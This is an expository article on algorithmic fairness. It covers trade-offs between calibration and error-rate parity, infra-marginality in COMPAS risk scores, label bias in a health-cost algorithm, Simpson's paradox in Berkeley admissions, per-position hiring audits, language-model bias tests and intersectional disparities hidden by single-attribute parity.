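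### The same conflict in scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people in either group with a score of 70%, for example, 70% have the outcome.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
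- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions resemble equalized odds, but they compare average scores rather than decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

The proof is short. Let y be the average score of applicants who would repay and x the average score of those who would not. Balance makes x and y the same in both groups, and calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. In the loan example, this gives two equations:

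0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

0.2y + 0.8x = 0.2

The only solution to the two equations is x = 0 and y = 1, so the lender would have to give a score of 100% to everyone who would repay and 0% to everyone else. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. The proof doesn't depend on how the lender arrives at the scores, so the theorem applies to a loan officer's estimates as much as to a computer's.

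*Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) points out that a calibrated score can still lead to decisions with equal error rates, so the theorem is overstated when people summarise it, as they often do, as saying that the two are incompatible. Suppose the lender gives half of the first group a score of 80% and the other half 20%. In the second group, 32 people get 50% and the other 68 get about 6%. If those scores are accurate and the lender approves everyone above 40%, the true and false positive rates are 80% and 20% in both groups. The balance conditions fail, because applicants who would repay have an average score of 68% in the first group and 41% in the second. Predictive parity fails too. A single threshold rarely equalizes the error rates as it does here.

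Smola and Smola (2026) recall in *The Pokémon Theorem* that researchers studying educational and employment tests found similar conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s. They show that the conflict extends to statistical parity when base rates differ. A score with the same distribution in both groups then cannot be calibrated in both, and if it also has equal error rates at every threshold, it carries no information about the outcome. These results apply to outcomes with two possible values. Grazioso and colleagues found that with three or more, statistical parity and equal error rates can coexist under very specific conditions.

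Smola and Smola also prove that no finite list of criteria can certify a system as fair, even when base rates are equal. They represent the difference between two groups' data as a vector in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion checks one direction in that space, so any finite list leaves other directions unchecked, and the groups can differ in those directions even if the system passes every test. But the remaining difference may be one that nobody has a reason to care about, such as a slight difference in when people opened their bank accounts.

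### How much a tolerance helps

Real tests allow some difference between groups, so exact impossibility might not matter much. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if a score nearly meets their three conditions, then either the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect, with how near depending on how much difference is allowed. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) calculates which combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and precision are possible when each may differ by up to five percentage points between groups. It finds many possible combinations when the base rates differ by less than 20 points, and it describes gaps of 10 to 15 points as common.

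The loan example has a gap of 30 points, and a five-point tolerance on each measure is not enough to satisfy all the criteria. If the first group's rates stay as they are, the best the lender can do within that tolerance is to approve 17 of the 20 reliable applicants in the second group and 12 of the other 80. Only 59% of those approvals would be correct, compared with 80% in the first group. But if 40 people in the second group would repay instead of 20, the lender could approve 32 of them and 9 of the other 60. The true positive rate would be 80%, the false positive rate 15% and the share of correct approvals 78%, all within the tolerance.

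Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for selections that met all three criteria within a tolerance and were still 70% correct. They found one at every selection rate for employment in New York, where the base rates were 49% for men and 44% for women. In a Bangladeshi diabetes dataset, where the rates were 90% for women and 45% for men, they found one only when selecting 5 to 10% of patients. They found none for a German exam in Ukraine, where the rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones, so a gap below 20 points does not guarantee success. Because the search used the true outcomes, it shows that such selections exist, but not that a lender or a school could find them in advance.

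Combining protected attributes makes the problem harder. The overall base rate for women lies between the rates for white and non-white women, and the same is true of men. The largest gap among the four combined groups is therefore at least as large as the gap between women and men, and usually larger, so Bell and colleagues expect fewer models to meet all the criteria.

### Why one threshold gives unequal error rates

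Error rates can differ even when the base rates are equal and the decision maker holds everyone to the same standard. Suppose a lender knows each applicant's exact chance of repaying and approves anyone above 50%. In one group of 100, half have a 90% chance and half have 10%. In another group of 100, half have a 60% chance and half have 40%. About 50 people in each group would repay, and the lender approves 50 in each. But it rejects about 5 people who would have repaid in the first group and about 20 in the second.

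| | Chances of 90% and 10% | Chances of 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and would repay | 45 | 30 |
| Approved and would not repay | 5 | 20 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |

Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. To find out whether a lender applies the same standard to everyone, an investigator would compare people close to the margin, which is the threshold. Error rates also include people far from the threshold, so they depend on how risk is distributed within each group. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that a gap in error rates reveals more about those distributions than about the quality of the decisions. In the Broward County data, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. With base rates that far apart, a single threshold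 will normally produce different false positive rates, however good the risk estimates are.

*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proposes measuring directly how far a system departs from a common standard, by comparing its decisions with those that a single threshold on true risk would produce. That is the right comparison for this purpose, but nobody knows the true risks outside an invented example.

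Corbett-Davies and Goel also argue that equalizing false positive rates can harm both groups. Suppose courts should detain anyone with at least a 25% risk of violent reoffending. In Broward County, the least harmful way to equalize the rates would be to set the threshold at 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (One sentence in the paper reverses these figures, but its conclusion requires this order.) Courts would then detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. If most victims live in the same community as the offender, Black communities would suffer more crime.

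A court could also equalize false positive rates by making its predictions worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel gradually discarded information that separated high-risk from low-risk Black defendants. The false positive rate for Black defendants fell to the rate for white defendants only when the predictions for Black defendants were barely better than chance.

However, people in the second group of the lending example still have a complaint. A reliable applicant there has a 60% chance of getting a loan, compared with 90% in the first group, because the lender's information distinguishes good from bad risks much better in the first group. If the lender could cheaply collect better information about the second group, its failure to do so might be unfair, and checking that both groups face the same threshold wouldn't reveal that unfairness. This doesn't seem to have happened in Broward County, where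 Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated that a score ranks a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender 76% of the time for Black defendants and 75% of the time for white defendants.

### Which criteria fairness requires

Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that a decision maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, choose an acceptable level of risk, and treat people with similar risks alike. This standard is more demanding than calibration. Suppose Black applicants tend to live in areas with high default rates, and a bank scores people only by postcode. If Black and white residents of the same area default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can use them to refuse nearly all Black applicants, including those with excellent incomes and credit histories.

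A score may also be calibrated for one attribute but not another. In Broward County, fewer than half of the women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. A judge who treated defendants with the same score alike would therefore treat women and men with the same risk differently.

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that most statistical criteria are not requirements of fairness. An article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes his example, in which each person has a coin and an algorithm predicts who will toss heads. The algorithm uses the weighting of each coin and predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%. Nobody could predict better, and the prediction doesn't depend on which of two rooms a person is in. But if the coins in one room have a 90% or 10% chance of heads, and those in the other have a 60% or 40% chance, the error rates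 will differ between the rooms, as they did between the lender's two groups. Hedden concludes that, of the usual statistical criteria, only calibration could be necessary for fairness, although failing one of the others may still be some evidence that something is wrong.

The article replies that Hedden's argument does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today. One important difference is that a coin's weighting is a fact about that coin, whereas a lender estimates an applicant's chance of repaying from the behaviour of other people with similar records. Decisions about which records to collect and who counts as similar can favour one group. Hedden's coin example refutes the claim that unequal error rates are always unfair, but it doesn't show how often they arise without unfairness in practice.

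*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) also rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. It suggests that these rates seem important partly because they sound like calibration. A reader who learns that COMPAS had a false positive rate of 45% for Black defendants might easily think that 45% of the higher scores given to Black defendants were wrong, when the figure was 37%. The paper treats calibration as important but not sufficient, because a miscalibrated score leads to unjustified differences in treatment. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that even calibration matters for fairness. He argues that people do not regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as proof of unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

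Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that a score's equal accuracy for both groups bears on what a judge should believe about a defendant, while fairness usually concerns what the judge does. She therefore gives more weight to the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS wrongly gave a higher score to 1.5 Black defendants for each one it wrongly scored low. For white defendants, the ratio was 0.76. Hellman does not think such a difference is unfair in itself, but she considers it an important reason to suspect unfairness. Her position is sensible, because the gap could result from different distributions of risk or from a lower threshold for one group.

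How much an error matters also depends on what the score leads to. Suppose that a higher score adds a year to a defendant's sentence. Chouldechova calculates that, among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences is one year multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, Black defendants who would not reoffend would spend about two and a half months longer in prison on average than white defendants who would not reoffend. If a higher score led to drug treatment or other help instead, the people wrongly scored low would have the most reason to complain.

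Treating equal risks alike also requires a threshold, and someone has to decide whose losses count in setting it. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that the best threshold for a bank may not be the best one for society, and that detaining a Black defendant might do more social harm than detaining a white one, which could justify different thresholds. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) objects that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision maker's interests, such as profit. He recommends studying how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between and within racial groups. In *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, Patty and Penn (2023) show that statistical criteria have no general connection with welfare, though under certain conditions equal error rates amount to envy-freeness, which roughly means that nobody would prefer the other group's treatment.

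The infra-marginality argument shows that equal error rates should not be a universal requirement. But a common threshold is not enough for fairness, which also requires accurate risk estimates and a defensible judgment of how harmful each kind of error is. In a courtroom, an unexplained gap in false positive rates is a good reason to examine both the estimates and the judgment.

### Several readings of one criterion

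People who agree on a criterion may still disagree about the result, because they can measure the same criterion in different ways. One example is Hellman's ratio of false positives (wrong approvals) to false negatives (wrong refusals). In the first group of loan applicants, the lender makes 10 of each error under both policies, so the ratio is 1. In the second group, the policy that makes approvals equally reliable produces 4 of each, so the ratio is also 1, but the policy with the same error rates produces 16 false positives and 4 false negatives, a ratio of 4. The results are reversed if an auditor divides the false positive rate by the false negative rate, instead of dividing numbers of people. The policy with the same error rates then has a ratio of 1 in both groups, while the other has a ratio of 0.25 in the second group.

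More choices arise when there are more than two groups. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Base Metric*, examine how researchers combine the results for many subgroups into a single fairness score. Most use the largest gap between any two subgroups, often without explaining why. Suppose two hiring systems have the following true positive rates for four subgroups:

| | Subgroup 1 | Subgroup 2 | Subgroup 3 | Subgroup 4 | Largest gap | Average gap |
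|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 10 points |
| System B | 82% | 82% | 65% | 65% | 17 points | 11.3 points |

System B is fairer if we compare the largest gap between subgroups, but System A is fairer if we compare the average of the six gaps between pairs of subgroups. Both measures apply the same criterion, equal opportunity, to the same data. Monnier and colleagues compared many such measures on 1,000 randomly generated sets of subgroup results. One set moved 853 places in the ranking when they used the largest deviation from the average instead of the total deviation.

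They suggest choosing the measure according to the harm at stake. For a system like COMPAS, where the main concern may be wrongful imprisonment, they would compare false positive rates and focus on the largest gaps, so that good results for most subgroups cannot hide a severe disadvantage for one. For broad income inequalities, they would compare selection rates and add up all the gaps, including the small ones.

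## How labels, categories and pooling distort the measurement

People can agree on a fairness criterion and calculate it correctly but still get a wrong result because of the data they used. The outcome column may record something other than what the decision was about, and the column for race or sex may misclassify people. Combining decisions from different departments or employers can also create or hide a gap between groups.

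### Construct validity

Many automated systems predict things that nobody can observe directly, such as how dangerous a defendant is, how good a teacher is or how much help a patient needs. Social scientists call such a thing a construct, and they call whatever they measure in its place an operationalization. Construct validity is the extent to which a number measures what people take it to measure. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) took this idea from psychology, education and political science and applied it to the study of algorithms. They argue that many of the harms researchers attribute to algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and its measure.

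Even measurements of height can be statistically biased. Men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, but men do so more often and by a larger amount. A researcher who used those profiles to compare the sexes would overestimate the difference in height, no matter how many profiles she collected.

A measure should also be reliable, meaning that similar inputs give similar results. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that rated teachers by their pupils' test results. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. The British benefits system Universal Credit had a similar fault. It added up a claimant's wages over a month counted from the date of her claim, so someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. The developers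 could have found this fault by checking whether the same claimant's calculated income changed with the start date.

Reliability is not enough to make a measurement valid, since a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is perfectly reliable. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of validity and treat each as a matter of degree.

| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
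| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Clifford's scores did not. |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Income alone underrates the social position of a wealthy artist who earns little. |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with established measures of the same thing? | One teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. |
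| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something else by mistake? | A measure of social position that matched gender perfectly would be suspect. |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that nobody used to build it? | Height should partly predict weight. |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already believe about the construct? | People of higher social position should tend to be healthier. |
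| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | A kitchen counter designed for standing height is useless to someone in a wheelchair. |

Agreement between measures, known as convergent validity, can mislead when the measures share a flaw. COMPAS counts a defendant as reoffending if police arrest him for a new offence within two years, which includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest. Its scores would probably agree with other tools that rely on arrests, but that agreement would reveal little about crime.

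A faulty label can create the conflict between fairness criteria. Suppose 40% of the defendants in each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest half of the reoffenders in one group and a quarter in the other. The recorded base rates are then 20% and 10%. Only the policing differs, but an analyst could not tell this from the arrest records alone, and would conclude that equalized odds and predictive parity are incompatible here because the groups behave differently.

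Jacobs and Wallach also consider fairness itself a contested construct. In their view, ProPublica and Northpointe were arguing about values rather than measurement. That seems right about COMPAS, though some disputes are about measurement, such as whether to calculate Hellman's ratio from error counts or error rates.

### Health costs as a label for health needs

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex conditions extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the scores, inputs and outcomes for one widely used product at a large academic hospital. Outside researchers rarely get access to all three. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients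 between 2013 and 2015.

The software predicted a patient's medical costs for the next year from one year of insurance claims, without any information about race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. This procedure assumes that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most, and that they cost the most. Obermeyer and colleagues tested the second assumption by comparing Black and white patients with the same score.

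| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Annual cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Annual cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

At the same score, the two groups cost about the same, but the Black patients were considerably sicker. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed that they had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia. This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may still lack transport or time off work, and earlier research had found that Black patients trust the health system less and that doctors perceive them differently. Software that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black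 patients are.

In symbols, if R is the score, C the cost and H the number of conditions, the software came close to

E[C | R, Black] = E[C | R, white]

while E[H | R, Black] was greater than E[H | R, white]. A tester who had only the cost data would have called the scores well calibrated.

Better predictions would not help. Suppose a year's care for each condition costs $2,000 for white patients and $1,600 for Black patients, who receive less treatment. A program predicts these costs perfectly, and a hospital admits everyone who will cost at least $8,000. White patients need four conditions to be admitted, and Black patients need five. If the label is "will cost at least $8,000", the program makes no errors in either group, so it satisfies equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration. A Black patient with four conditions will cost $6,400, so the hospital turns her away, and she counts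 as a true negative in the fairness test.

A test that compared selection rates without using labels would have wrongly suggested bias against white patients. Black patients made up 11.9% of the real sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the software selected them at about 1.6 times the rate of white patients. The impact ratio for white patients was about 0.63, which would count as evidence of adverse impact under the four-fifths rule. But Black patients had an average of 1.9 active conditions, compared with 1.2 for white patients, so the selection rates should not have been equal.

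To estimate how many Black patients the software had passed over, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That calculation used hindsight about who was ill. The researchers also trained three new models, which offer a more practical guide, in the same way except for the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

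| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The model became better at finding ill patients, whom the programme was meant to help, and worse at finding expensive ones. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same risk scores. A label that combined health with cost reduced this excess to 7,758.

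Doctors' judgment corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random among those with similar scores.

The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect label too. It includes only diagnosed illnesses, and the Black patients made fewer outpatient visits, so they may have had more undiagnosed illness. If so, the true gap was larger than the study found. The study also did not test whether the sickest patients benefit most from the programme. If some were too ill for extra appointments to help, choosing patients by even a perfect measure of illness would select some of the wrong people.

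### Who assigns the group, and whom it includes

A dataset's column for race or gender is also a measurement. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the meanings of race and gender vary between cultures and over time. They prefer that people report their own, and warn that inferring them from other data is likely to do harm.

Researchers still need rules for sorting self-reported race and ethnicity into groups. Obermeyer and colleagues put every patient who identified as Black in the Black group, including those who also identified as Hispanic, and put patients in the white group only if they reported no other race or ethnicity. This rule suited a comparison between Black and white patients, but the researchers acknowledge that it prevented them from studying people with more than one racial or ethnic identity.

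The options on a form can also distort the measurement. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied applicants to employers that used screening software from the company pymetrics. The form offered the US government's racial categories, although London was the most common city among applicants and many lived in India. A student in Mumbai and a Korean American in Ohio might both choose "Asian", but an employer could treat them very differently.

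A broad category can hide a large disadvantage to a group within it. Suppose an employer selects 60% of white applicants and 54 of 100 Asian applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. If 80 of the Asian applicants belong to one community and 20 to another, the employer may have selected 48 of the 80 (60%) but only 6 of the 20 (30%). The smaller community's impact ratio is then 0.50. The employer still passes a test of the broad category because the smaller community makes up only a fifth of it.

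Guessing people's race tends to hide gaps in a different way. Suppose an employer selects 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants, and an auditor infers race from names and gets a quarter of each group wrong. If the mistakes are unrelated to selection, the group the auditor calls white contains 75 white applicants, 45 of them selected, and 25 Black applicants, 10 of them selected. The auditor finds selection rates of 55% and 45%. The measured impact ratio is 0.82 instead of the true 0.67, so the employer passes. Mistakes that depend on selection could shrink the gap further or exaggerate it.

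Missing answers can also distort the measurement. Suppose a program recommends 60 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, but only 40 in each group state their race. If those 40 are typical of their group, an auditor will find roughly the right rates. But if 20 of the 40 in each group were recommended, both rates will be 50% and the gap will disappear. The auditor can't tell from the forms that state race whether those applicants are typical.

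### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35% of the women. With 12,763 applicants, chance could hardly explain the difference. But each department chose its own students, and when Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell examined the departments separately in a 1975 *Science* article, they found no general pattern of discrimination against women. *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) explains that the lawsuit against the university often mentioned in retellings never existed.

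The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a teaching page based on a statistics textbook, gives the figures for the six largest departments.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
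| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| Total | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

The overall impact ratio for women was 0.67, well below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. Yet women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments, and in the other two their ratios were 0.92 and 0.86. Only department A had a ratio below 0.8, and it was for men (0.76).

A group's overall rate depends on where its members apply as well as on how each department treats them. If Z is the department, then

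P(D = 1 | A = a) = Σ P(Z = z | A = a) × P(D = 1 | A = a, Z = z)

where the sum runs over all the departments. Just over half of the men applied to A or B, which admitted most of their applicants, but only 7% of the women did. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a difference between groups reverses after they divide the data. Berkeley is a loose example, since men still did slightly better in two departments.

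One remedy is to give each department the same weight for both sexes. The University of Pennsylvania calculates that if men and women had applied to the six departments in the same proportions, and each department had kept its admission rates for each sex, 39% of men and 43% of women would have been admitted. Department A accounts for all of that difference, because without it both rates are about 33%.

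Dividing the data by department doesn't settle whether Berkeley was fair. If the women who applied to department A were much better qualified than the men, perhaps because the field discouraged all but the most determined women, even their 82% admission rate could have been too low. The table doesn't include applicants' qualifications or explain why so few women applied to A. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell thought that women's upbringing and education had steered them towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Someone who blames the university for how it divided places among departments, or for how some departments treated women, would also object to the overall gap.

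*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) treats these as causal questions. It introduces a statistical test of causal hypotheses and compares several causal definitions of fairness on the Berkeley case. This is better than choosing between the two sets of percentages, but someone still has to judge whether an effect of sex through choice of department is unfair.

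### Adverse impact hidden in the overall figures

Pooling made a gap appear at Berkeley, but it can also hide one. Suppose the same company screens applicants for a warehouse job and an analyst job.

| | Warehouse job | Analyst job | Both jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants recommended | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 120 of 200 |
| Black applicants recommended | 105 of 150 | 15 of 50 | 120 of 200 |
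| Impact ratio for Black applicants | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The overall rates are identical because a larger share of Black applicants applied for the job with the higher selection rate. The equal overall rates don't help the Black applicants who applied to be analysts.

Bommasani and colleagues found something similar in data on 4.2 million real applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games that measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, the vendor pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played the games from how random people in its database played them. The model then recommended some applicants, and employers were unlikely to consider the others.

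Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The impact ratio of 0.90 passes the four-fifths rule and is similar to results published earlier by researchers from pymetrics. But the US guidelines apply to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues tested positions one at a time, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of those they could test. These positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black people. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions as often as the most successful racial group, they would have recommended 11,513 more of those applications. For Asian applicants, the study found adverse impact in 5.32% of positions, which received 14.74% of their applications.

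A position counted as having adverse impact only if its impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. The researchers tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. That left 772 positions for the Black comparison, so the 10.62% means 82 of those 772, not 10.62% of all 1,746. Even with 30 applicants in each group, selection rates of 60% and 40% would not differ significantly, but with 100 in each they would. Positions with many applicants are therefore easier to flag, which may partly explain why the flagged tenth of positions received a quarter of the applications.

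Testing hundreds of positions also produces false alarms. If two groups were treated equally, about 39 of 772 comparisons between them would still appear significant at the usual 5% level, in one direction or the other. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests and is designed to keep false alarms to 5% of the findings. It reduced the number of positions showing adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82, and chance is unlikely to explain most of those 82.

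The missing data are a more serious limitation, since about 60% of applicants have no race on record. Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to be too low because they could not count those applicants or test positions with too few answers. They are probably right about the totals, but the selection rates within a position could be too high or too low if the applicants who answered differed from those who didn't. Some of the data are missing because employers could choose not to have pymetrics ask for race. These gaps are less worrying because they don't distort the results for other employers, though the positions at employers that never asked remain untested.

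The study also reports results for sex alone and for race and sex combined. Few positions had adverse impact against women or men as a whole. Black women faced adverse impact in 8.48% of positions, which received 43.84% of their applications. For Black men, the corresponding shares were 9.67% and 35.43%. The researchers describe these disparities as similar to those for race alone. Dividing each race by sex also changes the comparison, so the higher shares of applications do not by themselves show that the models treated Black women worse than Black people in general. The most selected of eight subgroups normally has a higher selection rate than the most selected of four races, which tends to lower every other group's impact ratio.

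Adverse impact in a position doesn't prove that the employer broke the law or that the model chose badly. The study has no measure of how well applicants would have done the job. The models, as described, had none either, because their label recorded whether someone already worked for the employer. There is still a strong case for testing each position separately, because an applicant rejected for one job gains nothing from another employer's better record. Yet New York City's official example of a hiring audit appears to merge data from several employers.

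Testing positions separately can also hide the harm to people who are rejected everywhere they apply. Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten pymetrics positions, 4% (about 21 people) received no recommendations, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. That group is small, but the excess also appeared among the much larger numbers of people who applied to fewer positions. To detect this pattern, an auditor needs to follow individuals across employers.

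### Language models

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, produces text, often without making any decision that a tester could count. People use the same model for medical questions, job references and bedtime stories. Testers can send it paired prompts that differ only in a name or a stated group and compare the replies, as auditors do with job applications. They can also use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. One question might mention a man and a woman at a hospital and ask which is the nurse, when the correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Or they can collect open-ended output, such as a hundred stories about nurses, and count how many of the nurses are women.

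These methods can give different results for the same model. A model might give Emily and Jamal the same career advice and correctly answer that the nurse could be either person, but make the nurse a woman in 98 of 100 stories. It would pass the first two tests. Whether it fails the third depends, as with the pictures of chief executives, on whether the stories should match the workforce or represent the sexes equally. The results conflict only if someone treats all three tests as measures of a single quantity called bias. As measures of that quantity, the tests lack convergent validity, which is part of construct validity, though each may be a good measure of something narrower.

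The result of a paired-prompt test also depends on which feature of the prompts varies. Bommasani and colleagues cite 2024 research that found language models make racist decisions about people based on their dialect. Paired prompts that replaced "Black" with "white" but kept every sentence in standard English could miss this bias entirely.

Test results can also be unreliable because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and a small change in wording can alter the answer. A tester who asks each question once may mistake this variation for a difference between groups. Repeating the prompts reduces random error but doesn't correct biased scoring. Because reading thousands of replies takes so long, testers often use another language model to score them. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines these automated judges using the framework of Jacobs and Wallach, and distinguishes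 random from systematic measurement errors. If a judge consistently rates one dialect as less polite, scoring more replies will only make the wrong result look more precise. A second judge trained on similar text might give similar scores because it has the same bias, just as two risk scores based on arrests agree because they share the biases in arrest data.

Many tests also assume that a fair model treats every group alike, which is sometimes wrong. If a man and a woman of 30 each ask which cancer screening they need, a good answer will mention cervical screening to the woman and normally not to the man. A paired test that counts every difference as bias would penalise a model for this and reward one that mentioned cervical screening to neither. The tester has to decide in advance, for each prompt, whether the group should affect the answer. A model that always ignores sex would score 100%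 on a benchmark where sex should never affect the answer, but only 50% on one where it should affect the answer to half the questions.

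## How a system can pass on race and on sex and still fail non-white women

Incorrect labels or race records can hide a disadvantage, but a single-attribute test can miss one even when all the data are correct, because it compares averages. The approval rate for women averages the rates for white and non-white women, and the rate for non-white people averages the rates for non-white men and women. High rates for white women and non-white men can offset a low rate for non-white women in both averages, either completely or enough that the remaining gaps are too small to fail the test.

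### Exact parity on both attributes

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, from 400 white men, 400 white women, 100 non-white men and 100 non-white women. It approves 500 of them, as follows.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 180 of 400 (45%) | 220 of 400 (55%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| Non-white | 70 of 100 (70%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Everyone | 250 of 500 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

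Men, women, white people and non-white people all have a selection rate of 50%, so the lender has perfect statistical parity on sex and on race. Yet it approves non-white women less than half as often as non-white men, an impact ratio of 0.43.

To see why this is possible, compare each subgroup's approvals with the number it would have at the average rate of 50%. White men have 20 too few. Since men as a whole are exactly average, non-white men must have 20 too many. Non-white people as a whole are also average, so non-white women must have 20 too few, and by the same reasoning white women have 20 too many. If n is a subgroup's size and d is the difference between its rate and the average, then exact parity on both attributes requires

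n(white men) × d(white men) = −n(white women) × d(white women)

= −n(non-white men) × d(non-white men) = n(non-white women) × d(non-white women)

In the example, each of these products is −20. The surplus or shortfall is the same number of people in every subgroup, so it changes the approval rate most in the smallest subgroups. Twenty approvals are 5 percentage points for a subgroup of 400 and 20 points for a subgroup of 100. The lender could refuse every non-white woman and still pass both tests exactly if it approved all the non-white men, 62.5% of the white women and 37.5% of the white men.

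Because the signs alternate, non-white women cannot be the only subgroup below average under exact parity. White men must be below average too, while white women and non-white men are above it. A real lender seems unlikely to produce that pattern, but real tests don't require exact parity.

### What a tolerance allows

Now suppose the lender approves half of every subgroup except non-white women, of whom it approves 32%.

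| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 200 of 400 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| Non-white | 50 of 100 (50%) | 32 of 100 (32%) | 82 of 200 (41%) |
| Everyone | 250 of 500 (50%) | 232 of 500 (46.4%) | 482 of 1,000 (48.2%) |

The impact ratio is 0.93 for women and 0.82 for non-white people, so the lender passes both tests under the four-fifths rule. The ratio for non-white women is 0.64. This time, white men, white women and non-white men all have the same rate, and only non-white women have a lower one.

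How much of the disadvantage appears in each test depends on how large a share of the group non-white women are. If that share is s, their own impact ratio is r, and everyone else has the same selection rate, then

impact ratio for the whole group = 1 − s × (1 − r)

Non-white women are half of the non-white applicants and a fifth of the women, so the race test shows half of their 36% shortfall and the sex test shows a fifth. The lender would fail the race test only if the ratio for non-white women fell below 0.6. It would pass the sex test even if it refused them all, because the ratio for women would then be exactly 0.8, which still passes. If the lender had 400 non-white male applicants instead of 100, non-white women would be a fifth of both groups, and it could refuse every one of them and pass both tests.

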